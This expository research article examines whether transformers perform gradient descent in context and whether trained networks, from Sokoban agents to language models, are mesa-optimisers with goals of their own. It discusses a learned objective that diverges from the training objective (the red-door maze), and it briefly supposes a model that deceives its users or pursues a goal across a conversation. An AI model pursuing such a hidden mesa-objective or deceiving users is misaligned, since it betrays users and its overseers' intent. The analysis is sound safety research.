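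Among other differences from this set-up, a language model has a softmax, which would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and return a weighted average of the targets. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head couldn't match a gradient step. With two heads, the trained network subtracted one softmax from the other, which cancelled most of the error, but it still had difficulty matching the loss of gradient descent.

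In text, an input and its target also aren't in the same token. An earlier layer can copy both into one token, and von Oswald and colleagues saw signs of this in a two-layer network trained on separate tokens. The network reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train.

The causal mask also causes a problem, because it prevents earlier examples from attending to later ones. With a mask, the targets in the small example become 1.8 and 2, which are the errors of two different models, $w = 0.2$ and $w = 1$. According to an analysis described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the construction then becomes online gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks. That algorithm may never converge to the best fit.

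### What training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set up the usual test by training a transformer on prompts that each used a new random linear function of 20 variables, then testing it on unseen functions. The transformer came close to least squares, the exact best fit. Its error was 0.02 with 20 examples, the number at which least squares reaches zero error, and 0.0006 with 40.

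Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. Its loss matched that of one gradient descent step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training. When the researchers applied the layer repeatedly, with its update scaled down to 75%, both the layer and gradient descent kept lowering the loss for 50 steps. This is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis in any trained network, because the researchers compared the weights as well as the outputs.

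Deeper linear networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each layer:

$$x_i \;\to\; (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_i,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. With a small $\gamma$, this shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. For a five-layer network the match was almost perfect, but it required tuning ten parameters, and averaging the weights no longer worked.

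Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved why training a single linear layer should lead to a gradient step. They showed that the lowest possible training loss belongs to a layer that takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before stepping. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, the best layer multiplies that part of the gradient by

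$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With 20 examples and two directions of variance 100 and 1, the factors are about 0.009 and 0.16. Relative to the gradient, the step is 18 times as long in the low-variance direction as in the high-variance one. With unlimited examples, it would be 100 times as long. The sum in the denominator shortens the layer's steps when examples are scarce.

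These factors depend on the distribution of training prompts, not on the examples in the current prompt. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues prove a weaker result. At certain critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero, the network runs one preconditioned step per layer, but a critical point need not be a minimum. In their experiment with three layers, they did find weights of the predicted form, with a loss close to zero.

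Full transformers seem to learn something faster than gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, with softmax and causal mask, on 20-dimensional problems. They fitted a separate readout to each layer and compared its predictions with successive steps of known algorithms. An iterative form of Newton's method matched well. It improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$:

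$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k\sum_i y_i\,x_i.$$

In the small example, $S = 5$ and the sum on the right is 10. If both methods start from the same first estimate, $w$ approaches the correct value of 2 as follows:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, while Newton's method squares the relative error. Each transformer layer from about the third to the ninth made as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Fu and colleagues then gave half the input directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had before.

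Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's method in particular, because another fast method, BFGS, fitted similarly. They also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. But the proof uses attention with ReLU and no causal mask, and the trained layers progressed about three times as fast as this construction, so it doesn't explain how the trained layers work. The evidence, which comes only from outputs, rules out one plain gradient step per layer, but they acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can also reach Newton-like speed.

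Some networks may not iterate at all. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that uses LayerNorm to help compute the least-squares answer directly. This was the main mechanism in some networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, although something else improved the fit further. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a closed-form construction for masked linear attention. Giannou, Yang and colleagues showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. Because transformers can implement so many algorithms, showing that one could run a given algorithm doesn't establish that a trained transformer does.

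Unfamiliar prompts are a stricter test because a real algorithm should still work on them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on least squares and then changed the distribution of the targets. Its predictions were brittle, unlike those of gradient descent. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, 2025) also found that models predicting polynomials were almost perfect on familiar prompts but got much worse when the inputs or functions changed.

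Naim traces part of the failure to the final normalisation. Multiplying every target by 10 should multiply a least-squares prediction by 10. A network that reads its answer from a normalised vector can't keep scaling its answer this way, because the vector's length is bounded and so the answer is too. The single linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues has no normalisation, which may be one reason it followed gradient descent much further outside its training range.

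### The dispute over language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim. They argued that GPT models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the prompt, and they reported that in-context learning resembles explicit fine-tuning on real language tasks. Their theoretical argument starts from the output of a linear attention head, which has keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and a query $q$:

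$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)q = \Delta W\,q.$$

A gradient update to a linear layer is also a sum of outer products, each of an error vector and an input vector.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to every linear attention head, including one with random weights. What the head computes can always be written as a gradient step on some loss, because a step of size 1 on $-\sum_i v_i^\top \Phi k_i$ adds exactly $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ to the matrix $\Phi$. But this loss is linear in $\Phi$, so it has no minimum to approach. For the head to be learning the task, its values would have to act as errors on that task.

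Later versions of the argument have similar limits. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) extends the equivalence to softmax attention by introducing a separate reference model that takes the gradient step. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) draw a parallel with reinforcement learning for prompts that include scored attempts, which they say is exact only under simplifying conditions.

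Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of the context on a transformer block equals a low-rank change to the weights of its feed-forward part. The basic identity is short. If the context changes the attention output from $a$ to $a + \delta$, then

$$W(a + \delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\Big)a.$$

This holds for any $\delta$, whether or not it helps with the task. The equivalent weight change also depends on the query through $a$ and $\delta$, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

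Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some weights make a transformer run gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The literature often merges the two. The regression experiments train and test networks on the same kind of prompt, so they provide little evidence about training on text.

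Shen and colleagues first compared LLaMA-7B's weights with those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. At LLaMA-7B's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's query and key matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's matrices are far denser. This is weak evidence that LLaMA doesn't implement the construction, because rotating the coordinates of the token space would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

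Shen and colleagues' argument about order is better. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, then reordering the examples must affect both equally. Gradient descent on the average loss does not depend on order. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and significantly more than after fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can depend on order.

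They also fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples from its prompts, updating either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the implicit model might be. They then compared the ten most likely output tokens. These matched much more closely between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between a prompt and any fine-tuned model. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 36–49% accuracy on the four data sets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65–75%, which was comparable to in-context learning from a few examples.

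These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against a small implicit model, because Shen and colleagues couldn't search every part of the network for one. The researchers conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the evidence from Dai and colleagues with the same 1.3-billion-parameter models. One of the original measures is the cosine between the change that examples in the prompt make to a layer's attention output and the change that fine-tuning makes. But Dai and colleagues normalised the outputs before subtracting the original one. Normalisation shrinks the original output by different amounts before and after a change, so part of it remains in both differences and makes them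 look alike. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 in this way. Without the normalisation, the average score over six data sets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also added a missing baseline, an untrained model. The table averages their results over five data sets. The last column shows the same cosine for changes in the attention scores.

| Model | Attention output | Attention scores |
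|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Untrained, except for embeddings and LayerNorm | 0.12 | 0.10 |

An untrained model can't learn from its prompt, so a similarity of 0.09 is not evidence of learned gradient descent. The attention scores are slightly more consistent with the hypothesis, because the trained model has the highest average, though it doesn't score highest on every data set.

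Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning updates each layer with gradients from later layers, while in a forward pass a layer can use only the results of earlier ones. They therefore tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction, as in the logit lens, and learns only from that prediction's error. Over six data sets, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. These similarities are still low, and they suspect that side effects such as larger gradients explain some of the gain.

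Defenders of the gradient-descent explanation can reply that gradient descent is also sensitive to order when it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Deutch and colleagues themselves note this. It removes the contradiction in principle, but doesn't explain why LLaMA was more sensitive to order than the sequential methods that Shen and colleagues tested.

Researchers in this debate use "gradient descent" to mean different things. Dai and colleagues mean the gradient of the transformer's own loss with respect to its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues mean the gradient of a simple function, usually a linear model, that some layers might fit to the prompt. The tests on language models mostly target the first meaning, and Deutch and colleagues accept that the second, weaker version may hold. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to "only explain a limited part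 of a complex process".

They and others later studied a setting closer to language modelling. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training a transformer to predict the next token is enough to produce a gradient-based algorithm in its forward pass. The experiments used artificial sequences in which each element was a noisy linear function of the previous one. This answers the objection that researchers had trained their networks specifically to learn from labelled examples, but it leaves open whether the finding holds for text.

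Behavioural evidence also comes from real language models. A model is more likely to reuse a sentence structure it has just read. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that used this effect to argue for error-driven learning. If a model learns from its errors, a structure should have a larger effect when it is surprising for the verb. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that rare examples did influence the models more than likely ones. But Bayesian updating would also produce larger changes after surprising evidence, so the result doesn't distinguish between it and gradient descent.

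*The Alchemy of Thought* compared in-context learning with conventional classifiers trained on the same examples. In-context learning behaved similarly to both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the labels of the most similar examples without optimising anything. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes work by Yin and Steinhardt that points to another mechanism, in which larger models learn from a few examples mainly through "function-vector" heads that produce a compact representation of the task. A model that recognises a familiar task from its prompt may not need to fit anything to the examples.

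### Layers built to solve a regression

While this dispute continued, other researchers began to build the optimisation into the architecture. *Test-time regression* (2025) treats a sequence layer as a memory that should return the value $v_i$ when given the key $k_i$. Finding such a memory is a regression problem, which the layer solves again for each input. The designer chooses the kind of function to fit and the algorithm that fits it, as *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) explains. Softmax attention also belongs to this family, as a method that averages nearby examples.

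If the memory is a matrix $\Phi$, its answer to a query $q$ is $\Phi q$. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) classifies several designs by how they find $\Phi$. Linear attention takes one gradient step on all the pairs together. DeltaNet takes one step on each new pair and corrects the current error. The Mesa layer solves the whole problem exactly. With the keys 1 and 2, the values 2 and 4, a step size of 0.1 and a query of 3, they give:

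| Layer | $\Phi$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| DeltaNet | 0.92 | 2.76 |
| Mesa layer, with a penalty of 0.1 | 1.96 | 5.88 |

The correct answer is 6. After one pass, DeltaNet is slightly further from it than linear attention, but it would approach 6 if the pairs kept repeating. Linear attention's updates don't depend on its error, so three passes would take $\Phi$ to 3, well past the correct value of 2.

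von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made the Mesa layer practical for language models. Apart from gates that let old tokens fade, the layer computes

$$\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\le t}\lVert v_i - \Phi k_i\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Phi\rVert_F^2 = \Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\le t} k_i k_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

An earlier version updated the inverse one token at a time, which made training slow. MesaNet instead uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations that can process many tokens in parallel. It normally runs 30 iterations per query, but it performed the same with about nine on average when it stopped as soon as the answer was accurate enough.

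At a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text about as well as a standard transformer with the same backbone, though it did better early in a sequence and worse later. It scored 10.1% at unscrambling words from 100 examples, against the transformer's 7.0%, but did worse at translation. On tests that require finding information in the context, it scored 41.8%, the best of the recurrent designs but below the transformer's 52.3%.

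Related designs change the solver or the problem. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) also fits a penalised regression to the whole past, while *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) uses Bayesian filtering, which needs no iterative solver. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) proves that layers with an explicit inner gradient step can be rewritten as a form of linear attention.

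None of these designs is evidence that GPT or Llama optimises anything. A Mesa layer minimises its regression loss because its code calls a solver, and it would do so even with random weights. Training determines the keys and values, and therefore which regression the layer solves. As von Oswald and colleagues note, training discovers the objectives but not the optimisers. In a standard transformer, training would have to produce the solver as well, and only experiments on that transformer can show whether it did.

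MesaNet's results suggest that fitting a linear model to the context helps predict text. If so, training would favor methods of this kind. But the standard transformer was much better than MesaNet at finding information in its context, so it can't simply be running a cruder version of the same regression.

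## Does lowering a function make a model an optimiser with a goal?

A Mesa layer solves a regression problem for every query, so it is an optimiser in one sense, but few people would say it has a goal. AI safety researchers often use "optimiser" in a more demanding sense, and the second version of claim (c), that a trained model is a mesa-optimiser, is worth worrying about in that sense.

### Strong and weak definitions

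Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is called a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

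The mesa-objective may differ from the objective used in training. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door happens to be red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which without testing it in a maze with blue doors.

Under this definition, internal structure determines whether a system is an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, an example from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Filan considers the proposal that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were missing or acted randomly. A bottle keeps far more water with a cap than without one, so the cap would count as optimising the amount of water. A liver would count as optimising its owner's bank balance, since the owner couldn't earn anything without it. In *Frankfurt-style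 counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the proposal also excludes some real optimisers. A chess engine with an equally good backup makes no difference to the result of the game, but it still searches for good moves.

A still weaker definition counts as an optimiser anything that lowers some function, such as a ball rolling downhill. *Draft introduction to optimization* deliberately uses the word this broadly and treats agents as a special kind of optimiser. It also acknowledges the problem that one can take whatever path a system followed and declare it the ranking the system was optimising.

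For any transformer whose token matrix never repeats during a forward pass, we can define a function $f(Z^l) = -l$ that falls at every layer, even if the network is untrained. The existence of some falling function is therefore no evidence that a model is an optimiser with a goal. It is more informative if the network lowers a function chosen in advance, such as CRATE's, but the network may still be an optimiser only in the sense that a ball rolling downhill is.

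### From a derivation to a goal

Deriving each layer of a white-box transformer as a step that lowers a known function doesn't show that the model has a goal. Someone might infer from the derivation that the model searches for token matrices with low values of that function, that the function is its objective, and that its behaviour will serve that objective. These inferences would have several gaps even if every layer did lower its function, which the measurements don't establish.

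CRATE's objective scores activations rather than outcomes. If the weights for "dog" and "cat" are swapped in the final linear classifier of a trained CRATE that classifies animals, the network labels dogs as cats, but the coding rates and sparsity stay the same at every layer. The objective has the same value whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't be the standard by which the model selects one. The Energy Transformer comes closer to the strong definition, because its final tokens encode a completed image, so its energy is nearly a ranking of possible outputs.

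CRATE's function also changes from layer to layer, so there is no one thing that the whole forward pass searches for. (The Energy Transformer, which repeats a single block, avoids this problem too.)

The network's weights are trained on a different loss from the function its layers are designed to lower. This doesn't count against mesa-optimisation as such, because Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-objectives to differ from the training loss. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who may decide not to have children. But the different loss does limit what we can learn from the derivation, because the trained subspaces determine which token matrices a layer favours.

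A CRATE layer also doesn't compare alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A CRATE layer computes one new token matrix and passes it on without calculating the value of $R^c$. But gradient descent doesn't compare alternatives either, and Hubinger and colleagues count training by gradient descent as a search, which weakens this objection. Filan also regards gradient ascent as optimisation, because each iteration improves its objective a little. On this lenient reading, a network that really took gradient steps on one fixed function would be an optimiser, but it would be one by design, so it wouldn't show that training tends to produce optimisers.

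The largest gap is that a coding rate or an attention energy describes only the forward pass. After a language model produces a token, the computation starts again with a longer prompt. Neither function has a term for how that token will affect the reader, or even the rest of the sentence. Either function could be low in a model that helps its users or in one that deceives them. A model could also pursue a goal through a long conversation while its coding rate rose at every layer.

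### What a known objective would offer

The best argument for caring about the connection is that researchers could inspect a known internal objective. They could read its parameters, compute its value on unfamiliar inputs, and predict which of two options the model would favour before running it. Filan wants a definition of optimisation that someone could check from a program's code without running it, but later reported not knowing of one. A white-box network with a real guarantee of descent would at least make such a check possible for optimisation in the weak sense. Its objective would reveal a goal only if it also ranked outputs or outcomes.

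In-context learning offers a second argument. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer that learned to take a gradient step on the examples in its prompt, so training can produce an optimisation algorithm inside a forward pass. Attention already has nearly the form of a gradient step, so training doesn't have to build the whole algorithm from scratch. This makes mesa-optimisation more plausible, but the objective in that experiment is the error on a small regression problem. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out that optimising a regression loss isn't agentic behaviour.

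### Look-ahead in a chess network

More direct evidence of learned search comes from networks that play games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero without the separate tree search it is normally combined with. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and picks a move in one forward pass. The study uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

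If the network looks ahead in this position, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activation of one square into the run on the original board. When they copied the activation of the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) at layer 10, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

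They also found an attention head that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe (a small model trained to read information from activations) identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when it read the activations of an untrained network.

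These experiments show that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network processes several lines and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

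But look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer's top move was correct but the network's final move was not. The tests from Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. However, 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

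The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the positions after each move, this output rated the correct move above the one the network had chosen in 97% of these puzzles. That estimate may not have been available during the original forward pass. Still, a network that reliably selected moves by its own evaluation wouldn't behave this way.

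### Plans in Sokoban

The case for a mesa-optimiser is stronger for agents trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents studied are small recurrent networks, not transformers. They learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of the game, and they run their three layers three times before each move.

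Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would next enter it from and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

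Bush and colleagues then edited the activations to make the agent choose a longer route than it normally would. At the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of trials for the agent's path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits with random vectors of similar size. The agent therefore uses the plan that the probes decode.

A plan alone doesn't imply a search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also found a plan that influenced the agent's moves, this time on difficult standard levels, but they could not find a mechanism that compared the values of different plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

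In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the network's weights and found that particular channels of its state, the path channels, store future moves. Some of the weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a path and erases it. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both routes stayed active. Clearing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while clearing 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%.

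Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They have good evidence that the agent represents alternatives and has a mechanism for selecting between them, but their evidence that it has an objective is less convincing. Training penalised the agent for every step, yet the activity in the path channels does not measure a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the first route to connect is selected. The researchers interpret the activity as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. A stricter reader could say that selecting the first route to connect does not involve comparing scores.

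### Planned words in language models

The clearest evidence of planning in language models comes from rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes choosing the last word of a line in advance from improvising until the end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found advance planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line that ended in "grab it", representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. Changing the planned word changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

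Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both effects before they call something planning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model met this standard in simple sentences. For example, its representation of "accountant" helped it write "an" instead of "a" before that word. In couplets, steering the larger models towards a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyme did not make it easier to reach. Planning improved with size, so larger models may well do better.

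Results for other models are mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the future rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to produce the rhyme, while the others continued to use the word they had to rhyme with. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

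The architecture doesn't rule out deeper search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that performs depth-first search and looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or nine steps with six layers. It also proves that gradient-based training can find this construction, given suitable examples of step-by-step reasoning.

The rhyme experiments show that a representation of a future word can guide the model's choice of the words before it. They don't show that the model scores candidate words against an objective, or that it has any aim that lasts beyond the line.

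### Evidence that would bear on the strong claim

To show that a language model is a mesa-optimiser, researchers would need to find the options, their scores and the selection mechanism in the same model. Raising one option's score should make the model choose it and change the preceding steps to make that option achievable. The score should also predict the model's choices in situations unlike its training, such as the maze with blue doors. As the forgotten chess solutions show, researchers would also need to check that the search controls the output. Plotting how a coding rate falls from layer to layer does not test any of these requirements.

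Even confirming that a model performs an internal search wouldn't settle whether it has a coherent goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect one, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. A large collection of learned habits might push consistently towards one outcome without any search. To detect that, researchers would have to study what the model does in many situations, as well as how it computes each answer.
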